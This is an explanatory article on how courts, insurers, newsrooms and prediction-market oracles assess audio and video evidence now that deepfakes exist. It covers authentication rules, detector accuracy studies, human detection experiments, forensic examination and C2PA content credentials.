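# How courts, insurers, newsrooms and automated oracles judge recordings when audio and video can be faked

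## What changes when a recording can be faked?

Courts, insurers, newsrooms and the automated systems that settle online bets rely partly on recordings to decide questions of fact. For most of the last century, a clear video counted as strong evidence, mainly because few people could forge one. Generative AI, which produces new images, sound and video after training on existing examples, has largely removed that barrier. False recordings are now easy to make, and someone caught on a real one can plausibly claim it is fake.

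Synthetic media means audio, images or video that generative AI has made or altered. Much of it deceives nobody, but a deepfake is a synthetic recording that someone passes off as a genuine record of a person or event.

Suppose a passer-by's twenty-second phone video shows a driverless taxi entering a junction on a red light and hitting a small blue car. The car's owner sues the taxi company, and her lawyer offers the video at trial. She is the proponent, the party offering the evidence, and the taxi company, which objects to it, is the opponent. In a US federal court, the judge first asks for authentication, which means showing that the video is what the proponent says it is, rather than deciding whether it is true. The standard is low. The proponent needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding", which means enough for a reasonable juror to find the fact true, whatever the judge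 believes. The jury then decides the civil case by a preponderance of the evidence, asking whether each disputed fact is more likely true than not.

A claims handler at the owner's insurer has to decide only whether the video fits the dents, the repair estimate and the policy, and how much to pay. An editor who receives the clip from a stranger wants to know who filmed it, where and when, and whether the story can wait for the answers. Online traders may also have bet on whether a driverless taxi would hit another vehicle that month. An oracle settles the bet by reporting the real-world outcome to a program that then pays out. On some platforms, nobody has to examine the video. One user proposes "yes" as the answer, and the program pays out unless another user puts up money to object in time.

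### Why recordings came to outrank testimony

Most of what people know about events they did not see comes from what others tell them. The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings regulate this testimony. A speaker who knows that a video may exist has a reason to be careful, and a listener who doubts the speaker can sometimes check the recording.

American courts came to trust the camera for a related reason, according to *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026). A witness can misperceive, forget, lie or tell the story badly, and a camera seemed to do none of these things. In 1882 the Supreme Court of Georgia approved the use of a photograph of a victim's cut throat, saying it could not conceive of "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". Many people already knew that photographs could mislead. In 1861 Oliver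 Wendell Holmes, father of the later Supreme Court justice, joked that a lady's portrait might leave the finishing room ten years younger than it left the camera. In the same decade the photographer William Mumler produced portraits in which dead relatives hovered over the sitter, and experienced photographers who watched him work could not find the trick.

Courts use such pictures in two ways. In "pictorial testimony", a witness who saw the scene swears that the picture shows it fairly, and in theory the picture only illustrates the witness's words. Under the "silent witness" theory, the recording is itself the evidence, and someone who knows the equipment explains why its output is reliable. The passer-by who filmed the taxi could support the video as pictorial testimony. Footage from a traffic camera that nobody was watching would have to be admitted under the silent witness theory. Diamantis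 and colleagues point out that such recordings may reach a jury without anyone having examined how open they were to human tampering.

Neither approach made forgery impossible, but it stayed rare because a convincing moving picture required skill, time and money. Rini told Boag, in an interview for *New Philosopher*, that only giant Hollywood studios could have fabricated video of this kind until five or ten years earlier. These requirements fell in stages. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) describe a *New York Times* reporter who used a standalone desktop program to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. He used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, but the result was only semi-realistic, and he needed an experienced helper to make a better one. In October 2026, Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting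 back together* (2026) described doctored photos and invented paperwork as "a few taps away".

Lawyers disagree about how much it matters that recordings can be faked. Diamantis and colleagues hold that even a perfect fake poses the same challenge as a lying witness or a doctored photograph, because courts have never had to take evidence at face value. The opponent can ask who made the recording, why, and what else supports it. Starling Lab (2026), a research group based at Stanford, likewise thinks that judges can adapt the existing rules. Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator interviewed in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), accepts that forgery is old but stresses that it is now easier, faster and potentially more sophisticated.

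Both positions can be right about courts. But the reassuring one depends on cross-examination, and a claims handler with a photograph or an editor with an anonymous clip has no witness to cross-examine. People outside the courtroom relied more on recordings being hard to forge, so it matters more there that forgery has become easy.

### Two errors and the liar's dividend

An institution that relies on recordings can accept a fake or reject a genuine recording. An insurer, for example, might pay for damage that never happened, or refuse an honest driver's claim because the video looked odd. People in several of these trades worry about rejecting genuine recordings as well as accepting fakes, though public discussion focuses on the fakes. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked…*, O'Hanlon (2026) reported that a director of investigation at a British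 loss adjuster, a firm that examines insurance claims, was concerned that people were dismissing real footage as AI-made. Hazlett told Mach that the few deepfake cases in Canada so far have mostly involved a party attacking credible evidence as fabricated.

Reported cases are a poor guide to how often fakes are accepted or genuine recordings are rejected. A successful fake goes unnoticed, so it never becomes a reported case, and Hazlett warns against taking "false comfort" from the small number. A person whose genuine recording is rejected usually knows it and can complain, though proving that the recording is genuine may be hard. Counts of known incidents therefore probably understate accepted fakes more than rejected originals, but nobody knows how much more.

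Stricter checks catch more fakes but also tend to reject more genuine recordings. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 claim videos and 100 of them are fake, so the base rate (the share of fakes before any testing) is 1%. The insurer uses a detector, software that estimates from the file itself whether a video is synthetic. If the detector catches 90 of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos, it will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine videos. About 85% of the flagged videos would then be genuine, so a flag could justify a second look at a claim but not a refusal.

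How sure an institution should be that a recording is fake before rejecting it also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If rejecting a genuine video does nine times as much harm as accepting a fake, rejection makes sense only when the chance that the video is fake is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold falls to 50%, which is the reasoning behind the preponderance standard.

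People can also push an institution towards the wrong answer on purpose by calling a genuine recording fake. The advantage they gain because everyone knows that fakes exist is called the liar's dividend. Chesney and Citron introduced the term in an article they posted in July 2018, which the *California Law Review* published the next year. They argued that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because a sceptical audience can doubt authentic material just as easily. Teaching people to distrust suspicious videos may therefore help the guilty.

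*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the best-known test of the idea, partly supports it. The paper reports five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw a report of a real political scandal, and some then saw the politician dismiss it as fake news or a deepfake. When the scandal was presented as text, the dismissal raised support for the politician and worked better than silence or an apology. It largely failed against video. Two studies used video, and in only one of them did a version of the claim discredit the scandal. That version rallied supporters against the politician's opponents.

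This finding is reassuring about video, within limits. The participants were judging politicians and had no decision to make, whereas a juror may hear an expert argue for days that a clip is fake, and a claims handler may have a financial reason to agree. The finding also depends on how much people trusted video at the time of the experiments, and better generators could reduce that trust.

### Four institutions, four ways of being wrong

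Courts, insurers, newsrooms and automated oracles use very different procedures to judge the same clip. The oracle row below is based on Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy tokens that pay $1 each if they have picked the right outcome. Most of its markets rely on an oracle called UMA, and holders of UMA's own token vote on contested answers.

| Institution | What it decides | How fast | Standard | Who can challenge the result | What an error costs |
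|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Who wins a case, or whether a defendant is guilty | Months to years | Low bar to admit a recording; preponderance in civil cases, a much higher standard for a criminal conviction | The losing party, on appeal | Money, liberty, or an uncompensated injury |
| Insurer | Whether to pay a claim, and how much | Days to months | Policy terms and the company's own judgment, subject to law | The claimant, by complaint or lawsuit | A fraudulent payout, or a wronged customer and possible litigation |
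| Newsroom | Whether to publish, and with what caveats | Minutes to days | The organisation's own editorial rules | Nobody by right; people can seek a correction or sue | A false story, or a true one that comes late or never |
| Oracle (Polymarket with UMA) | Which side of a bet wins | About 2 hours if undisputed, 4 to 6 days if disputed | The market's written rules, then a vote if disputes continue | Anyone who posts a bond, typically $750, within 2 hours | Losing tokens are worthless |

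Courts decide whether to admit a recording separately from whether to believe it. They can tolerate a low bar for admission because a video that meets it may still persuade nobody. Insurers, newsrooms and automated oracles mostly decide only once whether to accept a recording.

*Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, discusses a claimant who uses AI to make real but minor damage look worse. When proof of fraud is not definitive, insurers often pay the undisputed amount and refuse the rest. Debevoise also warns insurers against slowing or wrongly denying legitimate claims, since a customer with a real loss can accuse the company of bad faith and a regulator may take an interest.

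Chesney and Citron expected news organisations to hold back real, disturbing footage for fear that it would turn out to be fake, and expected hostile groups to plant deepfakes to embarrass newsrooms. A newsroom that publishes a fake can correct the story, but many people who saw the original will not see the correction.

An automated oracle's mistakes are the hardest to correct. On Polymarket, a proposed answer stands if nobody disputes it within two hours, and *How Do Markets Resolve?*, Polymarket's guide, states that nobody can challenge it after that. A dispute starts a second round of proposals, and a dispute in that round leads to a debate of 24 to 48 hours, when people can submit evidence, and then a vote. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a fight over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. That dispute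 was about wording, not a recording, but a market that large would also give someone reason to put a lot of effort into forging a video.

### Three ways to test a recording

In detection, a specialist or a software tool examines the file for traces that a generator or editing program has left in the image or sound. It needs only the file, so it appeals to people who need a quick answer, but a determined forger can learn what the software looks for and remove it. Detection also can't catch a genuine clip of one crash presented as footage of another, because the clip contains no such traces.

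Provenance is information about where a file came from and how it was changed. Lawyers have long relied on one form of it, the chain of custody, which records who held an item and what they did to it, from its making to its use. In a 1976 federal case that Diamantis and colleagues cite, a bank's camera started only after the robbers had locked the staff in the vault, so no teller could confirm what the film showed. The court admitted the pictures because witnesses explained how the film was installed, how the camera started, who removed the film and who had held it since. Content credentials are a newer form of provenance. They are signed records attached to a media file under an open technical standard called C2PA.

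A good history can tie the taxi video to a particular phone at a particular minute, but it cannot rule out that the collision was staged. It also depends on trust in whoever keeps or signs the record. An essay in Tech Policy Press notes that a certificate of authenticity is worth little to people who distrust the certifier.

Corroboration means comparing the recording with other evidence. For the collision, that could be the height of the dents, the taxi's sensor logs, footage from a shop camera across the road, or the passer-by's answers to questions. Corroboration can still be used in the worst case Diamantis and colleagues imagine, a "deepest fake" that no examination of the file can tell from a real recording. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, also looks to institutional safeguards rather than digital ones. Corroboration takes time and people, which a court can usually find but an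 oracle with a two-hour window may not.

Exposing a fake requires something to compare it against. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a doctored photograph circulated that showed the student Emma González tearing up the US Constitution. In the original, she was tearing up a shooting target. Chesney and Citron say the damage stayed limited because the original was already widely available, journalists were paying close attention, and the forgery was poor. Forgeries are now much better, and a stranger's video of a collision at a junction usually has no published original to compare it with.

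## How reliably can people and software spot a fake?

Someone judging a stranger's clip with no published original has only the file, their own eyes and whatever software they can get, and none of these is dependable against the newest generators. People miss about half of recent AI videos. Software does well on the kinds of fake it was trained on and often fails on others. A forensic examiner with a few days and the phone that made the recording can usually learn much more, but most people who need an answer can't wait that long.

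### What gives a fake away

*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes the marks that generators leave as subtle and specific to each model. Most detectors are neural networks that learn which marks to use from files labelled real or fake. Some detectors score single frames and average the results. Temporal detectors track changes from frame to frame, such as a flicker that no camera would produce. A third approach converts the picture into frequencies, which separates fine repeating texture from the scene, so the result depends less on who or what is in the shot.

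Human examiners use clues that they can explain to others, such as sensor noise. The pixels in a camera's sensor respond to light slightly differently, so pictures from one camera share a faint fixed pattern that an object pasted in from elsewhere won't have. Examiners also look at lighting and geometry. *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (Kupferschmidt, 2026) profiles Hany Farid, a forensics expert long at the University of California, Berkeley, who checks whether shadows, reflections and physics are consistent. In the taxi video, the shadows of the taxi and the blue car should both point away from the sun.

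An examiner can check whether the mouth of someone speaking on camera matches the sound. A speaker has to close their lips to say "m", "b" or "p", and a poor dub leaves them open. Farid has also helped invent software that checks a person's mannerisms, vocal inflections and blood flow, according to a *New York Times* profile that the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) reposted. A living face changes colour very slightly as the heart pumps blood through it. Farid could sometimes measure this change in a real speaker, but found no pulse in an AI avatar.

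The way a device or program structures a video file is also a clue, even if nobody can see anything wrong with the picture. Forensic Focus' *Digital Video Source Authentication* describes a video of unknown origin. From the file's structure alone, an analyst can work out that an iPhone 6S recorded it and that someone sent it through WhatsApp. Editing software can also leave traces in that structure.

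### Scores in the laboratory and on real fakes

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake file a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector gets 100% and a coin toss gets 50%. The AUC measures only how well the software ranks files. It doesn't depend on where someone draws the line between "real" and "fake", which also matters a lot.

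Detection software scores very high on older test sets. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector with an AUC of about 99% on collections that researchers made under controlled conditions. The same detector scored 80 to 81% on WildDeepfake, a set of videos from the web.

Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set published in 2025 and built from deepfakes shared on social media during 2024, showed a much wider gap. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A detector that started with an AUC near 100% would end up near 50%, which is no better than chance.

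The image part of the set held 759 genuine and 1,191 fake pictures, so a program that called every picture fake would have scored 61%. Three open-source detectors scored between 61% and 69% even after extra training, and the best commercial one scored 82%. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) then raised the score of one of the simpler open-source methods from 63% to 81%, so some of the failure came from how people had set up the software, which can be fixed.

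No single benchmark has replaced Deepfake-Eval-2024, but researchers have since built several narrower ones. The most useful for video is probably *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), released in September. It contains 271 genuine clips of one person speaking and 2,420 generated ones from seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. The researchers had an AI model describe four frames of each genuine clip and gave that description to every generator, so the real and fake clips show similar people in similar rooms. All the clips are five seconds long, silent and in the same format, so a detector can't succeed by noticing that the fakes are shorter or sharper.

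Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors had scored AUCs between 76% and 94% on another set of face swaps and animated faces, but they scored between 44% and 70% on DF26. The one that had scored 94% fell to 50%, which is no better than chance. Results also varied by generator: one detector scored 93% on clips from an open-source generator and 27% on clips from Veo 3.1. A score of 27% means that, given a genuine clip and a fake, the software usually rated the genuine one as more suspicious.

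DF26 covers only silent clips of people talking, and all nine detectors came from researchers, so it doesn't show how well a paid service would do. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on paid services, using political material that had actually circulated. In September 2025 it tested commercial, academic and government tools on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfake incidents, including genuine files that someone had alleged to be fake.

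Academic and government detectors reached an AUC of at most 75% on images and 74% on videos. Paid image tools did better, and the most accurate, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% of images correctly. But four of the nine paid image tools scored below 65%, while several companies in the market advertise 98 or 99%.

Video was harder. About 81.5% of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three commercial video tools. The published rates imply that AI or Not missed 24 of the 141 fakes and flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos, while Hive Moderation flagged only three genuine videos but missed 93 fakes. (The paper's text describes Hive as tending to call real videos fake, but the figures are only consistent with the opposite.) Hive had the best AUC of the three, at 78%, so it was the best at ranking fakes above genuine videos, and its low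 accuracy came from where it set the cutoff for calling a video fake. A customer can't easily correct the cutoff, because that takes a set of files already known to be real or fake.

Thirty-two genuine videos is a small sample. Most of these tests also use few genuine recordings because they focus on fakes, so they measure missed fakes much more precisely than false accusations, the error that mainly concerns an honest claimant or witness.

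Buyers of detection software have no official standard for judging it. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, the US government has asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its AI Action Plan, to consider turning the institute's deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline.

### New generators, poor copies and small edits

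Most of the detectors in the DF26 test had been trained to find altered faces in otherwise genuine footage. A fully generated clip has no join between a false face and a real background, and its signs of fakery are different.

Shykula and colleagues tested how much of the failure came from old training material. They retrained the best detector on podium speeches from one open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tried it on other scenes and other generators. Its AUC rose from 67% to 97% on clips from Grok Imagine and from 77% to 96% on clips from Veo 3.1. Such a large gain from so little material suggests that modern fakes still contain detectable traces. But the score on Kling 3.0 didn't improve, and on one kind of clip from LTX 2.3 it fell from 87% to 67%. When the researchers trained on LTX clips instead, the average across all generators went down, and there was no way to tell in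 advance which training set would help.

Keeping up therefore means collecting samples from every new generator, which is the idea behind the benchmark that Roca and colleagues built for Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS. It was designed for breadth, with 250 images from each of 43 image generators, ten clips from each of 27 video and deepfake systems, and speech from 40 voice generators, for more than 50,000 items in all. Microsoft lists the benchmark's latest update as spring 2026. The builders ask developers not to train on it but admit they can't prevent this. They also advise people buying a detector not to rely on the benchmark to compare commercial products.

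Messaging apps and social networks also usually compress a video again each time someone shares it, which removes fine detail, including many of the marks of forgery. Lin and colleagues found that further blurring, compression or rotation changed most detectors' AUC by less than a tenth, probably because social networks had already degraded the files. Degradation can do more harm to cleaner files. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), the report of a competition with 337 participants, calls detection "nearly worthless in the real world" if slight degradation spoils it, and warns that forgers can degrade a file on purpose. Low resolution is a reason to doubt a verdict of either real or fake, since genuine clips also mostly reach editors and claims handlers in that state.

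A forger can also use a technique called inpainting, which involves marking one area of a genuine picture and having a generator fill in only that area. In the taxi video, a forger could change the traffic light from green to red and leave every other pixel alone, so the sensor noise, the shadows and the crash would all be real. Roca and colleagues say that partly edited images are generally harder to detect than fully generated ones.

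Detectors can miss short edits when they average scores across frames or check only a few frames. In the DF26 test, the frame-based detectors scored 32 frames per clip and averaged them. If four of those frames are altered and score 95%, and the other 28 score 10%, the clip averages 21%, which most users would read as "probably real". Lin and colleagues sampled ten random frames from each video for some of their detectors. If a forger alters one second of a twenty-second clip, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten frames comes from that second.

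Forgers can also attack the software by making changes to a file that are too small to see but cause a detector to misclassify it. Roca and colleagues found that an attack designed against one detector sometimes works against others, and they included 250 images altered this way in their dataset.

High scores on deepfake benchmarks may also reflect a general grasp of pictures and sound more than any skill at finding forgeries. The audit *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) put a very simple classifier on top of general-purpose AI models that had not been trained for forensics, and the combination scored nearly as well as specialised detectors on image, video and audio tests.

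### What people can see

Shykula and colleagues also had an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judge whether silent five-second clips were real or fake. Half the clips were fake, and volunteers could replay each one up to ten times. They correctly identified 76.0% of the genuine DF26 clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. On two other recent test sets of altered or animated faces, they caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

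The hardest fakes for people to spot came from a version of LTX 2.3 that starts from a real first frame and generates the rest. Volunteers called those clips fake 25.2% of the time and genuine clips fake 24.0% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. Software found the same clips fairly easy, with three detectors scoring AUCs of about 80% or more. But people caught 76.5% of the clips made by Grok Imagine, while eight of the nine detectors did worse than chance on them. So it makes sense to use both people and software, though when they disagree, someone still has to decide which to believe.

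*The Authentication Illusion*, which Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier posted in November 2026, is the study that bears most directly on courts. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), they asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. Participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text.

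Participants too often accepted synthetic images and audio as real and dismissed genuine video and text as fake. Those with legal training did no better. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people were most confident about the medium they judged worst. Doing the task made them less confident, but the size of the drop had little to do with how badly each person had done.

The two studies disagree on video. Shykula's volunteers believed most genuine clips, while Wang's participants doubted too many of them. The choice of clips could explain this, because 28 items spread over four media leave only a handful of videos, and one or two odd-looking genuine ones would shift the result. The viewers also differed, and silent clips of people talking remove a cue viewers would normally check. These results are too weak to show whether jurors lean towards belief or doubt. Both studies do support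 the narrower conclusion that ordinary viewers can't be relied on to separate real video from fake, and in Wang's study judges and lawyers did no better.

Some results are more encouraging. *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (University of Florida, February 2026) reported that software was up to 97% accurate on still pictures of faces, where people couldn't tell real from fake, but that people beat the software on video. People's advantage on video presumably depends on which generators made the videos, since their results in DF26 varied so much between generators. *What happens when AI detectors fail?* (Pal, 2026) describes research in which structured training greatly improved people's ability to spot AI-generated faces. This training teaches people the flaws of existing generators, but developers are working to remove those flaws.

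Farid's own experience illustrates the limits of expertise. He has begun to fail his own perceptual tests, and he said "I feel like I'm going blind" in the June profile, which PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarised. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that he said deepfakes now evade tools he created.

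Yet Farid remains confident that he can solve almost any case if he has time. In an as-told-to essay that Tech News for G33ks (2026) reposted, he says that human sight and hearing aren't good enough but that computational tools are, with "a little bit of time". These statements are consistent if he means that any one tool can fail but a patient examiner with many tools still succeeds. His confidence is a professional judgment, not a measured error rate, and he co-founded GetReal, a company that works in this field. Newsrooms also lack the time he needs. Farid told his students that the half-life of an average social media post is under 90 seconds, and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over".

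### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a recording is fake. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how well this works (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). Its analysts used OpenAI's generator Sora to make 20 videos, each illustrating a claim already known to be false. They removed Sora's visible watermark with a free online tool and uploaded the videos to three chatbots. For each video they asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which made 40 prompts per chatbot.

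Without the watermark, Grok failed to identify the video as AI-made in 38 of 40 prompts (95%), ChatGPT in 37 (92.5%) and Gemini in 31 (78%). NewsGuard counted refusals as failures because they don't warn the user. With the watermark, Gemini made no mistakes, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. Grok attributed one watermarked clip to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT's answers mentioned this limit in only 2.5% of the tests, and were more often confident and wrong. Google said that Gemini uses an invisible mark called SynthID to verify content made with Google's own AI, and does not verify other content. Gemini recognised all five of the images made with Google's AI that NewsGuard tried.

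The test used no genuine videos, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots would call a real one fake. The test is also nearly a year old. The Decoder presumed that the versions tested were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their makers have all released stronger models since.

Lin and colleagues had found chatbots more capable, with GPT-5 reaching an AUC of 85% on political videos, ahead of all three commercial video detectors. One likely reason is that paid chatbots can search the web, and much of that political material was already famous. Finding a fact-check of a well-known video is useful, but it doesn't involve examining the file, and a search won't help with a private clip of a collision that nobody has written about.

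### What a flag is worth

Most of the videos that the insurer's detector flagged in the earlier example were genuine, because only 1% of the claims were fake. A flag is more likely to be correct when fakes are more common. If a detector is right 90% of the time on both fakes and genuine files, which is better than any of the video tools above, about 8% of its flags are correct when 1 file in 100 is fake.

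Now suppose that 30 in 100 are fake. Out of 10,000 files, the detector, with the same error rates, flags 2,700 of the 3,000 fakes and 700 of the 7,000 genuine ones, so about 79% of its flags are correct. In general, if a fraction b of the files is fake, the share of correct flags is 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)).

| Share of files that are fake | Chance that a flagged file is fake | Chance that an unflagged file is fake | Chance of a fake behind an "86%" score |
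|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 24% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% | 72% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 86% |

The last column is for a score like the one in the title of *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026), a paper on how courts should treat AI forensics. At best, 86% is the share of fakes among files with that score in the set the developer used to adjust the scores. The probability that a particular file is fake can be very different. The column assumes that half the files in the set were fake and that the developer adjusted the scores properly, so that 86 of every 100 files with this score were fake. The score then multiplies the odds of a fake by 86/14, or about six. In a pile with 1% fakes, a file with this score is still genuine 94% of the time.

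Many scores can't be read even that way. The number may be the raw output of a neural network that nobody has checked against real outcomes, or an average over frames. A detector that does no better than chance on a new generator can still output "86%". Someone who receives such a score should ask how often the tool gives 86% or more to genuine files of the same kind and compression level, and what share of files like the one tested are fake. If the vendor can't answer the first question, the score is close to worthless as evidence.

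The base rate isn't easy to know either. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported in October 2026 that Farid estimates half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If he is right, an editor checking viral clips is in the bottom row of the table. A company checking ordinary motor claims is probably nearer the top, and some insurers now run screening tools on that kind of material. The base rate can also change within one office. If a handler sends only already suspicious claims to the detector, more of them will be fake, and each flag is more likely to be correct.

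The share of accusations that are wrong can rise from one in ten to nine in ten as fakes become rarer, even if the skill of the person or program checking stays the same. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 people and found that varying the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told real speeches from false ones.

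A second detector helps less than it seems to. If 1% of recordings were fake and the two tools made mistakes independently, a second flag would raise the chance that a recording is fake from 8% to 45%. But developers often train detectors on the same public collections, and both tools may wrongly flag a badly compressed genuine video. Asking the claimant for the original file is usually a better second step.

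### The phone rather than the file

Forensic examiners ask for the original because a file may have been copied or altered since it was recorded. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a standards body for forensic examiners, says in its *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* (2024) that an examiner tests whether a video's content, context and structure match what people say about it. The examiner asks which make or model of camera produced the file, whether it came directly from that camera or is a later copy, and whether anyone has altered the content. SWGDE recommends answering these questions by comparing the file with a known sample from the device said to have recorded it.

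A copy can't settle these questions. If a file was sent through WhatsApp, a lack of editing marks means little, because re-encoding may have erased them. A clean result counts for much only if the examiner can establish that the file is the original. Forensic Magazine's *A Real Evidence Lead or a Deepfake Fraud?* advises examiners to take the questions one at a time, since a file may come from the right model of phone and still be an edited copy.

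An examiner who has the phone itself can check much more. In the taxi case, the examiner could film test footage with the passer-by's phone and compare its noise pattern and file structure with those of the disputed clip. The phone's records may show when the camera app created the file, and photographs from the minutes before and after may show the same street in the same weather. To pass all these checks, a forger would have to fake the surrounding records too, which makes forgery harder. But the checks require the owner's cooperation or a court order, and some days of an expert's time, so they are realistic for litigation and large insurance claims and unrealistic for most other recordings.

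Filming a screen can defeat even this examination. If someone plays a fake on a good monitor and records it with an ordinary phone, the new file is a true camera original, with the right structure and sensor noise and an accurate time stamp for when the phone filmed the screen. Camera software that cryptographically signs each recording as it is made has the same weakness.

An examiner may still notice that a video was filmed off a screen. The monitor's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's to produce ripples, its refresh rate can cause flicker, and everything in the scene is the same distance from the lens. The phone's location data may also place it in a living room rather than at the junction shown in the video. But compression can hide the ripples, and a careful forger can film from the right place. A filmed screen doesn't prove bad faith either, since a shopkeeper who wants to hand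 over security footage quickly may just point a phone at the monitor.

Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what's real* describes an examination of this type. A security video appears to show a man's son firing a gun in an alley, and there are signs that an AI system may have altered the footage before somebody recorded it from a screen. A commercial detector flags anomalies around the shooter's face. Reverse image searches for the face turn up nothing. More recent footage from the same camera shows the same brickwork, so the alley is real. The examiner then finds that the jacket, hands and wall have the coarse grain of a camera working in harsh light, but the face is slightly smoother, as if it came from a cleaner source.

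The examiner used the detector's flag to decide where to look, and other footage from the same camera to determine which part of the scene was genuine. That other footage has to come from the security system's own recorder, because a phone recording of the monitor doesn't include it. Many recorders overwrite old footage automatically, and if the owner doesn't save it in time, the phone recording is the closest available copy of the original.

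## What can content credentials prove?

A forensic examiner infers from a file what probably happened to it. With content credentials, the camera or program that makes a file logs what it did and signs the entry, so that nobody can change it later without breaking the signature. If the passer-by's phone had signed the taxi video as it recorded, a claims handler could confirm within seconds that nobody had altered the file since. The signature would not show whether someone had staged the collision, which is easy to forget when a picture carries a badge.

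The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in February 2021. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) is version 2.3 of the technical specification, dated January. Version 2.4, released in April, added a standard field for describing the AI model behind a file.

### How the signing works

A credential starts with assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time, the place, or what an editing program did. One assertion has to tie the credential to the file with a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Anyone can recompute the hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different string.

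The phone or program then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each one. It signs the claim with a private key, which the device or company keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the private key made the signature and that the claim hasn't changed. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest.

Suppose a forger changes the traffic light in a signed photo from green to red. The picture no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If he puts a new hash there, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If he corrects the claim, the signature fails, and he can't make a new one without the private key.

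A forger can still discard the whole record and sign a new one with his own key. Certificates are meant to stop this by having an authority vouch that a public key belongs to a particular signer. Websites rely on the same kind of certificate, and C2PA (2025) says it prefers existing, tested technology to anything new. C2PA also keeps a trust list of the authorities that issue certificates to the hardware and software that sign media.

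Software that checks credentials, which C2PA calls a validator, can give a manifest three grades. A "well-formed" manifest follows the format. A "valid" one also has a sound signature, made while its certificate was in date, and the certificate has not been revoked. A "trusted" one is valid and has a certificate that leads back to an authority the validator accepts. A forger who makes his own certificate could reach "valid", so an app that showed the same tick for both grades would make his manifest look trusted. Users can also tell a validator to trust a particular signer, so a newsroom could add a regular freelancer's key.

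Anyone can set a phone's clock wrong, so the signer can ask an outside time-stamping authority for a signed statement of the time. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these authorities. The stamp proves that the signature existed by that time, but not when the recording was made. The gap is normally seconds if the phone is online, but it could be days if the phone is offline and gets the stamp later. Time stamps also let a credential outlast its certificate, because a validator can confirm that the certificate was valid at signing.

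### One photograph, from the phone to a website

Suppose the passer-by also photographed the two cars with a phone that signs its photos. The file carries one manifest when it leaves the phone. A validator lists the phone's maker as the signer, gives the time, shows a thumbnail of the scene and reports that the manifest exactly matches the picture.

She then opens the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA, crops it, and uses a generative tool to remove a rubbish bin. Under C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the program should create a new manifest that begins with an "opened" action, which points to the phone's picture as its parent, and then lists the edits. The removal is labelled as the work of a trained AI model, and the program can also mark which part of the picture the model changed. A picture that came entirely from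 an AI generator would start with a "created" action and the same label.

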